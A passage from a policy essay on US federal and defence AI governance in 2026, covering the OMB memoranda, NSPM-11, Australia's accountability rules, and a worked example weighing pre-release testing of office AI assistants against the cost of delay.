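| National Archives memo | August 2026 | Federal agencies | Decisions on which AI material to keep as records |

They are not equally binding. The official who directed GAO's review described the 2021 principles as a memo rather than a department instruction. The two budget office memoranda replaced Biden administration rules, and GAO describes them as guidance for accelerating the use and purchase of AI. The memoranda require testing before deployment and human oversight when AI is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Staff can use the same assistant to draft a travel memo, which these requirements don't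 cover, and to write the reasons for refusing a veteran's benefit, which they could cover. The National Archives deals with this by banning high-impact uses of its assistant unless the chief AI officer approves.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of 2024, which came with a list of banned uses and minimum safeguards for risky ones. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the new memorandum speeds up AI adoption while ensuring that systems are robust and controllable and lines of accountability stay clear.

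Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it pays only lip service to civil liberties. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers it alongside an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a turn towards caution after a freer period. Both readings are possible because the memorandum names assurance and accountability but so far gives little detail on either. The legal summary on Mondaq predicts that agencies will turn them into contract requirements. If those requirements include an accuracy test on the department's own documents, Klare's reading will look correct.

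Australia has assigned responsibility more clearly. Its policy for civilian agencies requires each one to name an official accountable for its use of AI and to publish a statement describing that use, so citizens and auditors know whom to ask. But the policy doesn't cover defence or the intelligence agencies, so it offers no model for the case of the Chinese ship. Naming an official also gives one person a reason to find out how accurate the AI summaries are, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

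### Whether delay is the greater risk

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, before GAO or the senators called for more caution, Hegseth complained that the department's staffing and committee cycles take months or years. He argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended.

For office assistants, he has a good case against long delays. A newer model usually makes fewer factual mistakes, so waiting for approval prolongs errors that could be avoided. The wait doesn't make the model safer if a committee meets for half a year without testing anything. Staff who find the approved tool out of date may also go back to a public chatbot.

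GAO replies that staffing the responsible AI division would help the department meet its goal of adopting AI faster. Owen Daniels, the Georgetown researcher, similarly thinks the military should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing, since testing shows users where a system works. A commander who has seen an assistant's error rates can allow it for leave forms but not for threat assessments. Without those rates, she may ban or allow it for both.

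An invented example shows when a short test is worth the wait. Suppose staff produce a million documents a month with an assistant, and 2% of them go out with a mistake. A new model might halve that to 1%, or raise it to 3%. If it is better, delaying it by two weeks for a test causes 5,000 mistakes that the department could have avoided. If it is worse and nobody tests it, it adds 10,000 mistakes a month. After six months, when somebody finally notices, there are 60,000. The test prevents more mistakes than it causes if the chance that the new model is worse is above:

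**5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 60,000) ≈ 8%**

If users would notice the problem within two weeks anyway, the threshold rises to 50%, and the department might as well release the model at once. Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest where users notice errors quickly, as they do when a script crashes, and weakest for summaries that leave out a qualifier, because a reader without the source may never notice the omission.

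For most office work, the department can test a new model and still release it quickly. It could give the model to 50,000 users in the first week while everyone else kept the old one, and have experts compare a thousand memos from each model. If the new model did better, the remaining users could have it well within the 30 days.
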